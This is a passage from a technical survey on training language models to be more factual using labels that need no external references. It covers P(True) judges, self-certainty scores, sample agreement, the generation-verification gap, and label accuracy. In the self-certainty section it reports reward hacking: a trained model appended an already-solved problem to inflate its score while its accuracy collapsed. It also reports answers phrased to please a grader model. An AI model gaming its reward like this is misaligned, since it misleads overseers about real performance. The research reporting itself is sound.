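where $q$ is the question, $a$ is the sampled answer and $\pi_\phi$ is the judge in training. It looks like the DPO loss without the frozen reference model and without $\beta$. Because $\sigma(\log u - \log v) = u/(u+v)$, the expression inside the outer logarithm is just the right verdict's share of the probability given to the two options. If the judge gives 0.6 to the right verdict and 0.2 to the wrong one, the share is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. With the numbers reversed, the loss is 1.39, and a judge that puts 99% on the wrong verdict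 pays 4.6. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive. If a judge can't tell a group of answers apart and 70% of them are correct, its loss is lowest when it gives "True" a share of 0.7, which is what calibration requires.

Zhang and colleagues kept duplicate answers in the data and report that this helped calibration. Suppose 25 of the 30 answers give the right year and the other five each give a different wrong one. With duplicates, the judge is trained on 25 true examples and five false ones. Without them, it is trained on one true example and five false ones, and learns to rate answers as unlikely to be true on a question the model usually gets right. Kadavath and colleagues also used duplicates when they trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question. If 20 of 30 sampled answers were correct, the training data included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10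 labeled "I don't know".

The questions came from 49,862 Wikipedia prompts and 32,500 prompts from 17 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a collection of tasks intended to be too hard for the language models of its time. The mixture was meant to cover both things the model knew and things it didn't. With 30 answers per prompt, there were 2,470,860 examples, and the judge was tuned on them in a single pass. This tuned copy of the model only makes the labels, while DPO starts from the original model.

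This version uses external knowledge once, to train the judge. Training takes tens of thousands of questions with known answers, though they need not come from the field where the labels will be used. The judge can then score new biographies without consulting a document, so its labels are reference-free in that sense. But Zhang and colleagues go too far when they describe the whole framework as working without external knowledge.

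It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better self-knowledge. The judge is trained on sampled answers marked against gold ones, so it may learn new facts as well as get better at recognising what it had already learned. The Wikipedia prompts make this a concern because FActScore also checks biographies against Wikipedia. New facts are unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since the tuned judge was also better at separating right from wrong answers on medical exam questions, which were not among its training sources.

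### Certainty about each token

A third kind of label uses a score computed from the model's token probabilities, so it needs neither repeated answers nor a True/False question. The simplest score is the average log probability of the tokens the model chose.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, use the whole distribution instead. Self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely:

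$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_i) = -\frac{1}{nV} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\big(V\, p_i(j)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, $V$ is the vocabulary size, $p_i(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$, and $U$ is the uniform distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Higher self-certainty means the model is more confident.

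With a vocabulary of four tokens, the uniform distribution scores 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 score 1.27. The last distribution scores much higher even though it is evenly split between two tokens, because the measure rises when other tokens have probabilities close to zero. A model that puts nearly all its probability on Ma being born in 1953 or 1955, split evenly between the two, can therefore get a high certainty score.

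Self-certainty also doesn't depend on which token the model picked. A biography that gives the birth year as 1953 gets the same score at that token as one that gives 1955, so a wrong year can affect the score only at later tokens. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a mistake in the first step of an algebra problem was followed by lower scores for the later steps. But in a biography, the next sentence seldom depends on the birth year.

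### Self-certainty as a reward

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models with self-certainty as the only reward. Their method, Intuitor, samples seven solutions to a problem, subtracts the group's average self-certainty from each solution's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Reinforcement learning then makes solutions with above-average self-certainty more likely. Unlike a preference pair, these scores preserve how much the solutions differ in self-certainty. On a test of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% when the reward was based on correct answers.

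The model could easily exploit the reward if the scorer stayed fixed. After about 100 updates, it learned to append a problem it had already solved, which raised its self-certainty while its accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues prevented this in their experiments by scoring with the current version of the model. But when Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried self-certainty rewards on Qwen and Llama models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, performance collapsed in every setting under prolonged training.

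Neither team tested recall of facts, and I expect less benefit there. A model can become more certain of a mathematical answer by working through more steps, but more steps will not produce a cellist's birth year. DPO on a fixed set of biographies would at least prevent the model from finding new ways to raise its score during training, though it would still learn any habit that the high-scoring biographies share.

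### Why wording contaminates the score

Most tokens in a biography don't decide whether a claim is true. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a 2026 paper on confidence measures, calls a single token too small to carry a meaning and a whole response often too long to judge for correctness. If a biography has 200 tokens and only one of them decides the birth year, doubt about that year moves the average over all tokens by 1/200 of its size. An unusual turn of phrase can easily move the average more.

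*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates three kinds of uncertainty in a token's probability: uncertainty about which kind of claim comes next, which words express it, and what the fact is. Only the last matters for fact-checking. Suppose that after "Yo-Yo Ma was born in", a model gives 0.50 to "Paris", 0.35 to "1955" and 0.15 to "1953". The probability of "1955" is low mostly because the sentence could have named a city. Among the years alone, it is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.70.

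The paper's method, claim-conditioned probability, makes this kind of correction and groups alternatives that mean the same thing. It requires matching each claim with the tokens that express it. P(True) doesn't require this matching, as *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) notes, because a developer can ask the model about each extracted claim separately.

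An assertive tone is an even poorer guide than token probabilities. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a larger model rate how doubtful Llama-3.1-8B's answers sounded, and compared the ratings with semantic entropy. The correlation was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions and 0.05 on another. They could also make the model sound more or less sure by shifting its internal activations along a single direction. A labeller that rewarded confident wording would mostly change how the model phrases its answers.

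### Combining an answer with a verdict

The signals fail in different ways, so several researchers have combined them. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model five of its own samples before asking whether one of them was true. The model then has to compare rival answers, such as 1953 and 1955, which it can't do when separate True/False prompts show it one answer at a time. This clearly improved judgements of short answers but helped less with long ones.

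Kang and colleagues combine agreement with self-certainty. They rank $N$ samples by self-certainty and give the sample at rank $r$ a vote of $(N - r + 1)^p$. A larger $p$ gives the ranking more weight. Suppose the two most certain of five samples answer 1955 and the other three answer 1953. With $p = 0$, every vote is equal and 1953 wins by three to two. With $p = 1$, 1955 wins by nine to six. They introduced this weighted vote because some samples have misleadingly high self-certainty, and picking the most certain sample did worse than a plain majority vote on mathematics problems with clear answers.

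Mi and colleagues treat the model's yes-or-no verdict on its answer as a second answer that might be wrong. They train one small classifier to predict from the model's internal signals whether the answer is true, and another to predict whether the verdict is correct. The answer is true exactly when the verdict is a correct "yes" or a wrong "no". So if the verdict on "1953" is "yes" but the second classifier gives an 80% chance that this verdict is wrong, the claim has an 80% chance of being false.

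Training pushes each classifier toward the prediction the other implies. Afterwards, only the first classifier is needed, so the model doesn't have to produce a verdict for each new answer. Using the verdict in training improves accuracy slightly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best version classified 77.5% of answers correctly, compared with 75.4% for the same classifier trained without the verdict and 64.6% for the verdict alone.

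Like Self-Knowledge Tuning, this method needs answers already marked right or wrong. It also needs access to the model's internal states, so it can't be used on models available only through a company's interface. Mi and colleagues built it to detect errors in short answers and left long articles to future work. To label biographies with it, a developer would first have to split them into claims, as Zhang and colleagues do.

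## How can a model teach itself facts it already gets wrong?

Reference-free labels can't add facts that the model lacks, so any gain in accuracy has to come from something the model already contains. If a model never learned that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1955, sampling it 20 times or asking it to judge its own claims won't supply the date.

A model may recognise right answers more reliably than it produces them, so it can pick the better of two answers to the same question. It may also be more accurate on some subjects than on others, so it can make fewer mistakes by writing about those. The evidence for better recognition is mixed, and labels for long responses probably work mostly by steering the model towards subjects where it is more accurate.

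### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea of better recognition into a measurement. Their generation-verification gap is the gain in accuracy from letting a model filter its own outputs by its own judgement:

$$\text{gap} = J(f_w) - J(f), \qquad J(f) = \operatorname*{average}_{x}\; \sum_y f(y \mid x)\, u(x,y), \qquad f_w(y \mid x) = \frac{f(y \mid x)\, w(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} f(y' \mid x)\, w(x,y')}$$

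- $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$.
- $u(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so $J(f)$ is the model's accuracy.
- $w(x,y)$ is a weight based on the model's own verdict, for instance 1 for answers it accepts and 0 for answers it rejects.
- $f_w$ is the distribution of answers that remain after this filtering.

Suppose a model correctly dates Ma's birth to 1955 in 60% of samples and wrongly to 1953 in the other 40%. When it checks these answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Accepted right answers then make up 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of all samples, and accepted wrong answers make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. So 75% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 60% before checking, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero.

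For a single question, the formula reduces to the covariance between $w$ and $u$, divided by the average weight. The covariance is zero when $u$ is constant. So if every sampled answer to a question is wrong, the gap on that question is zero however good the model's judgement is, because there is no right answer to keep.

The gap measures what filtering could gain before any training. The model still has to learn to imitate the filtered answers.

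### Almost no gap on trivia

Song and colleagues measured the gap on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with short factual answers. Each model answered every question 128 times, then judged each answer "Correct" or "Incorrect". The score was the probability of "Correct", much like P(True). One filter kept the highest-scoring fifth of the answers to each question, and another kept every answer that scored at least 0.8. The results for Qwen-2, Alibaba's family of models, appear below beside the gap on school mathematics problems.

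| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap, top fifth | Trivia gap, 0.8 cutoff | Mathematics gap, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.5% | −0.06 points | −0.05 points | 3.39 points |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 points | 0.02 points | 5.27 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 points | −0.05 points | 4.66 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 points | −0.05 points | 2.38 points |

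No gap on trivia reached one point, including in the other 17 models Song and colleagues tested, from the Qwen-1.5, Llama and Yi families. They call such tasks "unimprovable". They reason that answering a trivia question and checking the answer both depend only on whether the model learned the fact. With a mathematics answer, by contrast, a model can check the working.

This result is too limited to justify the word "unimprovable". The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the trivia results cover only one-word verdicts, which were unreliable even in mathematics. Filtering by one-word verdicts lowered one 14-billion-parameter model's mathematics accuracy by 5.6 points, while filtering by verdicts that followed written reasoning raised it by 1.8 points.

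Agreement between samples is also a different filter from a verdict, and *Inside-Out* gives some idea of what it can do. That study sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 hard questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Averaged over three models, the accuracy was:

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random from the samples | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding (always taking the most likely next token) | 21.2% |
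| The most common sample | 22.0% |
| The sample the model gave the highest probability | 22.3% |
| The best-scoring sample, using a classifier trained on the model's internal states | 23.7% |
| Any right answer among the samples | 44.3% |

Choosing the most common answer gained 8.7 points over a random sample, the baseline in Song's formula. Greedy decoding gained 7.9 of those points without any labels, so most of the benefit of agreement here came from removing the randomness of sampling. A model trained to prefer its most common answers could improve in the same way, which would make it about as accurate as it already was with greedy decoding.

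The last row shows that the 1,000 samples included a right answer for 44.3% of questions and were all wrong for the rest. The best method found the right answer for only about half of those 44.3%, and it needed answers already marked right or wrong to train its classifier.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) controlled what the models were trained on and found a clear difference between recognition and recall. They invented 150 facts, such as that the drug Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They then trained two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

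Two kinds of questions tested each fact during training. A generation question asked what cures a disease. A verification question gave either the right cure or a wrong one and asked whether it was correct. The models were trained only on plain statements of the facts, never on these questions.

In every model, verification improved before generation. For a period, the models judged candidate cures well above chance but could hardly ever name the cure themselves. More training usually closed this gap, although the smaller Phi-4 model's generation never caught up with its verification. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so it didn't show when the gap opened or closed.

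After further training on about 1,000 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, the models' ability to name the cures collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models.

In the third experiment, the team rewrote the training sentences with a new answer and continued training. The models soon gave the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked to verify each answer, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that the new sentences included no statement that the old answer was false. In such a model, a label based on P(True) would barely distinguish the two answers, while one based on agreement would favour the new answer because the model produces it almost every time.

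### Tests on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Nobody outside the companies knows how often GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 saw a given fact in training. Davidson and colleagues therefore used public records from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers. They made the wrong candidates by altering the true figures, for example by raising or lowering a share price by as much as 2%.

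Verification and generation were both weak on the least-covered facts. As coverage increased, verification improved first and generation followed. On lottery numbers, generation did not catch up with verification for any year.

On average, GPT 5.4 gave the right answer 45% of the time and the right verdict 73% of the time. This gap suggests that models recognise more than they can recall, but the comparison needs to be corrected for guessing, because a verdict has only two possible values and a model with no knowledge would get half of them right by chance.

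Suppose a model states and verifies a share $k$ of the facts correctly. For the rest, suppose it answers wrongly and guesses the verdict, with a 50% chance of being right. Its verdicts will then be right with probability $k + (1-k)/2$. The last column below gives this probability, using the measured share of right answers as $k$.

| Model | Right answers | Right verdicts | Right verdicts expected from knowing or guessing |
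|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

Every model is within two points of the formula except GPT 5.4 nano, whose verdicts were worse than coin flips. So on average, these models show no sign of recognising facts they can't recall. GPT 5.4 nano would have the largest gap in the table, 39 points, if we counted the raw difference.

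The averages hide a real difference on facts with moderate coverage. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. At that rate, 75% of its verdicts should be right, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, an average of 84%. If the model judges a true score and a false one for the same game, and the two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the true score in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases and only the false one in 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%.

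Those are good odds, but labelling training data is harder. In the basketball example, one candidate is always true and a program generates the false one. A labeller has to compare the model's own answers, which may all be wrong and which the model presumably rated as plausible.

Plausible errors seem harder to reject. Davidson and colleagues asked language models which song held a given position in the weekly Billboard chart, and offered them either a random song from the top ten or the song that had held that position in a nearby week. The models rejected the nearby week's song less often than the random one, particularly when the two weeks were adjacent.

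More reasoning didn't solve the problem. Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium left its share of right answers at 45%. At medium effort, the model accepted more true statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61%, down from 64%).

### How far do the two studies conflict?

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Natural Questions shows no gap because its facts are so well covered that models can generate the answers as well as they can verify them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41.5% of the questions correctly and the smallest 6.5%, so most of the facts were far from fully learned. The explanation works only if the models had learned some facts thoroughly and others hardly at all, with few in between, which is possible but wasn't measured in either study.

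Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of the gap. Suppose a model never names Hoibalbali but, when asked about specific drugs, accepts only that one. It has the largest possible gap by Davidson's measure but a gap of zero by Song's, because filtering can't keep an answer that the model never gives. A model that either knows a fact or guesses would also have a gap of zero by Song's measure, even though its raw verification accuracy would exceed its generation accuracy.

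Models can sometimes recognise facts that they can't reliably recall, mostly facts that appeared a moderate number of times in their training data. Using this ability to improve their answers is harder. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether their models could improve by choosing among their own sampled answers. Song and colleagues did test this on facts, and found almost no gain.

### Choosing answers and choosing topics

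Song's formula gives every question a fixed weight, as an exam does. A biography is different because the model decides which questions to address. If $s_q$ is the share of a model's claims that answer question $q$, and $a_q$ is its accuracy on that question, its factual precision is the sum of $s_q a_q$ over all questions. Marking the values after training with a prime, the change in precision splits into two parts:

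$$\text{change in precision} = \underbrace{\sum_q (s'_q - s_q)\, a_q}_{\text{choosing topics}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_q s'_q\, (a'_q - a_q)}_{\text{choosing answers}}$$

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time about which instrument Ma plays and 40% of the time about the year of his first recording. Half of its short biographies mention the instrument and the other half mention the year, so its precision is (0.95 + 0.40) / 2 = 67.5%. If training makes every biography mention the instrument instead of the year, precision rises to 95%. The model would still get the year right only 40% of the time, but its biographies no longer include it.

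This requires only that the model's confidence is higher for the question it usually gets right. The model doesn't need to know when Ma made his first recording, as long as its answers to that question vary. *Inside-Out* makes the related point that classifiers that detect false statements may be picking up the model's uncertainty, and that knowing an answer is wrong doesn't require knowing the right one.

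Choosing answers is riskier. Suppose the biographies still cover both subjects equally often, and training makes the model always give its most common answer. The model then always gets the instrument right. If its wrong dates for the recording are scattered over many years, the right date is the most common one, and precision reaches 100%. But if the wrong dates, which make up 60% of the dates it gives, are all the same year, training reinforces that error and precision falls to 50%.

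The distinction also explains how confidence can detect errors well while the gap on trivia is close to zero. The AUROC that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy compares answers to different questions, which a model must do to choose topics. Song's gap compares different answers to the same question, and a model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

Choosing topics works only if the prompt leaves the model a choice, as "Write a short biography of Yo-Yo Ma" does. A question like "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?" leaves none unless the model is free to decline. Choosing topics can also leave the reader with fewer correct facts, since a model that avoids a subject it gets right 40% of the time omits the correct answers along with the errors.

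### What long-form labels probably teach

Tian and colleagues' labels score the question behind each claim rather than the answer, so training on them almost necessarily works by changing which topics a model writes about. This training can't directly teach the model to prefer the right birth year, but it can teach it to write about birth years less often if its answers about them vary.

P(True) and other scores based on the claim itself could improve both the topics and the answers. How much they improve the answers depends on whether the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, which it mostly couldn't do on trivia.

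Training with better labels also produced little improvement. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. The preferred response was the known correct answer, and the rejected one was the model's most frequent wrong answer. The questions set the topic, so any gain had to come from better answers rather than a different choice of topic. On new questions about other facts, accuracy rose by only about one point on average across Natural Questions and two other trivia datasets.

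If DPO with correct labels hardly improves a model's answers about new facts, DPO with the model's own labels is unlikely to do much better. The comparison isn't exact, because the preferred answers in the correct-label training came from the dataset, whereas factuality training uses pairs of the model's own responses. Still, a large gain in long-form precision most likely comes from the model changing what it writes about. A developer could check this by asking the trained model direct questions about the subjects it now avoids. If it answers them no better than before, the gain came from the model's choice of topics.

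### Recovering facts that a model rarely states

Reinforcement learning did much better on the same questions. Yang and colleagues had each model answer every training question five times and rewarded right answers, drawing new samples as the model changed. They told the models to answer without reasoning first, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points on average. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%.

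The models gained little new knowledge from training. Afterward, they did as well with one or two attempts at a question as they had with 16 or 32 before. With 256 attempts, the trained and untrained models found nearly the same number of right answers. Training had mainly made the models more likely to give right answers that they already gave occasionally.

Some of the measured gain may come from answers becoming easier to grade. A separate language model graded each answer by comparing it with the known one, and the team checked these grades against human ratings of 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The grading model accepted 45 of the earlier answers and 59 of the later ones, a rise of 14. People accepted 56 and 64, a rise of eight. The samples are small, but they suggest that the trained models also learned to phrase their answers in ways that the grading model was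 more likely to accept.

These rewards depended on reference answers, which the grader always had. The references matter most for questions that a model had got wrong in all 128 of its initial samples. Training only on those questions produced 83% of the full gain, because correct answers occasionally appeared during training and the reward made them more common. Labels based on agreement among the initial samples would have marked a wrong answer as correct for every one of these questions. Without training, taking the most common of 32 answers improved accuracy only slightly.

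Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, describe how labels on other questions could also improve a wrong answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and rewarded whichever answer was most common among its samples. On 66 of the 134 hardest test problems, which the model had not trained on, its most common answer was wrong at the start. After 20 updates it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change.

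A model uses the same weights to answer every question, so training on one question affects its answers to others. Wilson and colleagues estimate that in a typical batch, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answer. Wrong labels therefore do little harm if they push the weights in unrelated directions and cancel out. Flipping 20% of correct labels at random left the average direction of the update unchanged, while flipping the same share by a rule based on response length changed it greatly. Wilson and colleagues expect this cancellation to fail where errors have a common cause, such as a widespread misconception.

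Unlike mathematics problems, which share methods, facts such as two cellists' birth years can't be inferred from each other. Yang's models still improved on facts absent from their training, so some part of recall seems to carry over between facts, and labels that are mostly right might improve that part too. Factuality training usually applies DPO to pairs labelled once, before training starts, which is poorly suited to this. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen copy of the model delivered far less of the useful update than labels from the current model, even though they were nearly as accurate.

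## How closely do the labels track the truth, and which errors do they miss?

DPO learns only which of two responses a label prefers. What matters most is therefore how often the label prefers the more accurate response, but researchers seldom measure that. There are three ways to compare labels with the truth:

- How well does confidence separate true claims from false ones? The usual answer is an AUROC.
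- How closely does a response's average confidence follow its FActScore? The answer is a correlation across many responses.
- How often do a reference-free label and a retrieval-verified label pick the same response from a pair? The answer is a percentage, where 50% is guessing.

No study appears to have published the percentage of labels that are right for Tian and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues. Studies do report many AUROCs and a few correlations, which give a rough estimate of that percentage under some assumptions.

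### Separating true claims from false ones

Zhang and colleagues tested P(True) on five multiple-choice datasets by having Llama-2-7B judge right options and randomly chosen wrong ones. They tested the model before and after tuning it on answers already labeled right or wrong.

| Dataset | AUROC before tuning | AUROC after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 0.51 | 0.59 |
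| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday situations) | 0.80 | 0.85 |

On questions about misconceptions and medicine, the model was barely better than chance before tuning. Tuning improved all five scores, but three stayed below 0.70. These scores may also overstate how well the model judges its own answers, because the wrong options came from the datasets rather than from the model.

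Llama-2 is from 2023, and newer models judge trivia much better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions and later dropped one whose answer was in dispute. They compared three signals:

| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated along with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
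| P(True), stated in reply to a second prompt | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

One model made only nine errors and the other eight, so a different score on a single error could move an AUROC by as much as 0.1. The order is still interesting because older models showed the opposite. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy beat P(True), and in tests by Mi and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, SelfCheckGPT classified 82% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 71% for the model's own verdicts.

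Part of the reversal may come from the small number of samples. With three further answers, agreement can take only four values, which leaves many ties. Another likely cause is that newer models repeat more of their remaining errors in every sample.

P(True) also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Meyer's team reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the scores of between 4% and 9% of the same answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A preference label has no threshold, but such a shift can still reverse the ranking of two responses with similar scores.

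Good results on trivia don't carry over to every task. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) measured AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) when three models answered questions about tables. One of them, a Gemini model, reached 0.81 when it stated its confidence instead. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 very hard science questions from GPQA. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement and 0.19 for P(True), a difference well within the margin of error.

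Very small models do poorly too. In *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters reached 0.69 when they evaluated their own answers and 0.64 when agreement was used as the score. Semantic entropy was higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones, the reverse of what it should be.

### Claims taken from long responses

Short trivia answers are an easier test than claims extracted from a biography. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far on long text. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded every claim against the relevant Wikipedia article.

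The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models, using the best version of each score:

| What the score measures | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the claim in ten other responses to the prompt | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Agreement among answers to a question made from the claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Match between each sentence and the closest sentence in other responses | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 |

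The method in the first row is close to SelfCheckGPT, but applied to claims instead of sentences. A more elaborate version links claims and responses in a network and scores each claim by how central it is. It did about as well, reaching 0.80 at best.

The middle row matters most here because its method is the most similar to the one behind Tian and colleagues' labels. In one version, a program estimates expected confidence as the share of five further answers that exactly match the first.

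Bouchard and colleagues attribute the weak results to the questions generated from the claims. From the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", a language model might produce "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so different answers can all be correct. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but reveals the answer.

The score also ignores what the response claimed, so any separation has to come from some questions being harder than others.

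Tian and colleagues took more care over their questions and used 20 samples, so their labels may have done better than this row suggests. Still, the gap of roughly 0.1 between the first two rows is large, and the better method needs no questions.

The bottom row is relevant to the low-compute labels of Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, which are made by grouping similar sentences across responses. Sentences are hard to score because they mix true and false claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 72% of its claims right in the biographies, but the grader accepted only 46% of its sentences.

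Meyer and colleagues also ran a much smaller test on biographies. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave its confidence in each. The AUROC was 0.88, well above any in the larger study, but only five of the 100 claims contradicted Wikipedia, and one of those had a confidence of at least 0.90. The prompt also asked for exactly five checkable claims, so the model could pick facts it was sure of.

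### From claims to whole responses

Averaging the claims' scores gives a score for the response. When Bouchard and colleagues compared these averages with FActScores across biographies, the best method for each model had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. On science and geography, the best correlations were 0.37 to 0.62. The exact-match version of the question-based score had correlations of 0.29 to 0.57 on biographies.

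Averaging the scores of all the claims in a biography worked better than using only the lowest score, which reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17.

The average log probability of the response's tokens gave a correlation of 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini models. Developers who want to use token certainty as a label should therefore test it on their model before training.

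A correlation $r$ can be turned into a rough pair accuracy. If confidence and FActScore both follow bell curves, the response with the higher confidence also has the higher FActScore with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 give 70% to 77%. The question-based range of 0.29 to 0.57 gives 59% to 69%.

These percentages apply to pairs of biographies about different people, since each model wrote one graded biography per person. Confidence and accuracy are both higher for better-known people, so differences in fame make the label more accurate on these pairs. A preference pair compares two biographies of the same person, so fame doesn't differ and the label is probably less accurate.

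### How often does the label pick the better response?

Pair accuracy can also be calculated from how well the model's confidence separates true claims from false ones. Suppose two biographies of Yo-Yo Ma contain 20 claims each, with 80% correct in one and 60% in the other. The model's confidence averages 0.8 on true claims and 0.6 on false ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for each group.

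The AUROC is the chance that a score drawn from the higher distribution exceeds one drawn from the lower. The difference between two draws has a standard deviation of $0.25\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.35. The means are 0.2 apart, or 0.57 of these standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.71 if the scores follow bell curves. That is within the range Bouchard and colleagues found for their better methods.

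The better biography has an expected average confidence of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76, and the worse one has 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72. A difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy therefore produces an expected difference of 0.04 in confidence. The difference between two averages of 20 claims has a standard deviation of $0.25\sqrt{2/20}$, or 0.079, so the expected gap is about half a standard deviation, and the label is right about 69% of the time.

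If the biographies differ by only one correct claim, the expected gap falls to 0.01 and the label is right about 55% of the time. In general,

$$P(\text{label is right}) = \Phi\big(z\,\Delta\,\sqrt{n}\,\big), \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

- $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, which gives the probability of a value below a given point, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.
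- $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' shares of correct claims.
- $n$ is the number of claims in each response.

For responses with 20 claims, the formula gives:

| AUROC on claims | One more correct claim | Two more | Four more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 52% | 55% | 59% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 59% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 65% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 72% | 87% |

Even a score with an AUROC of 0.9 does little better than guessing when one response has only one more correct claim than the other. Pairs this close are common. If each claim were independently true 65% of the time, two biographies with 20 claims each would differ by about 2.4 correct claims on average. With the AUROC of 0.71 from the example, the label would be right in about 63% of the pairs where one response is better.

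This assumes that errors in the confidence scores are independent across claims, which may not be true. If the model confuses Ma with another cellist halfway through a biography, several false claims could all get high scores. A correlation of just 0.1 between the errors within each biography would lower the accuracy in the original example from 69% to 62%.

Dependence can also help. If half of the claims appear in both biographies and the labeller gives each shared claim one score, the errors on those claims cancel and accuracy rises to 76%. This is a good reason to reuse scores instead of drawing new samples for every biography.

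The formula also relies on published AUROCs, which usually pool claims about many subjects. A score with a high pooled AUROC may still be bad at choosing between two responses to one prompt. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found a gap of this kind on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Some confidence signals separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC as high as 0.965, but weighting votes by confidence never reliably beat a plain majority vote across 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. The two votes differed in only 1.5% of cases, and in those cases the weighted vote was right 56% of the time.

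### The nearest direct measurement

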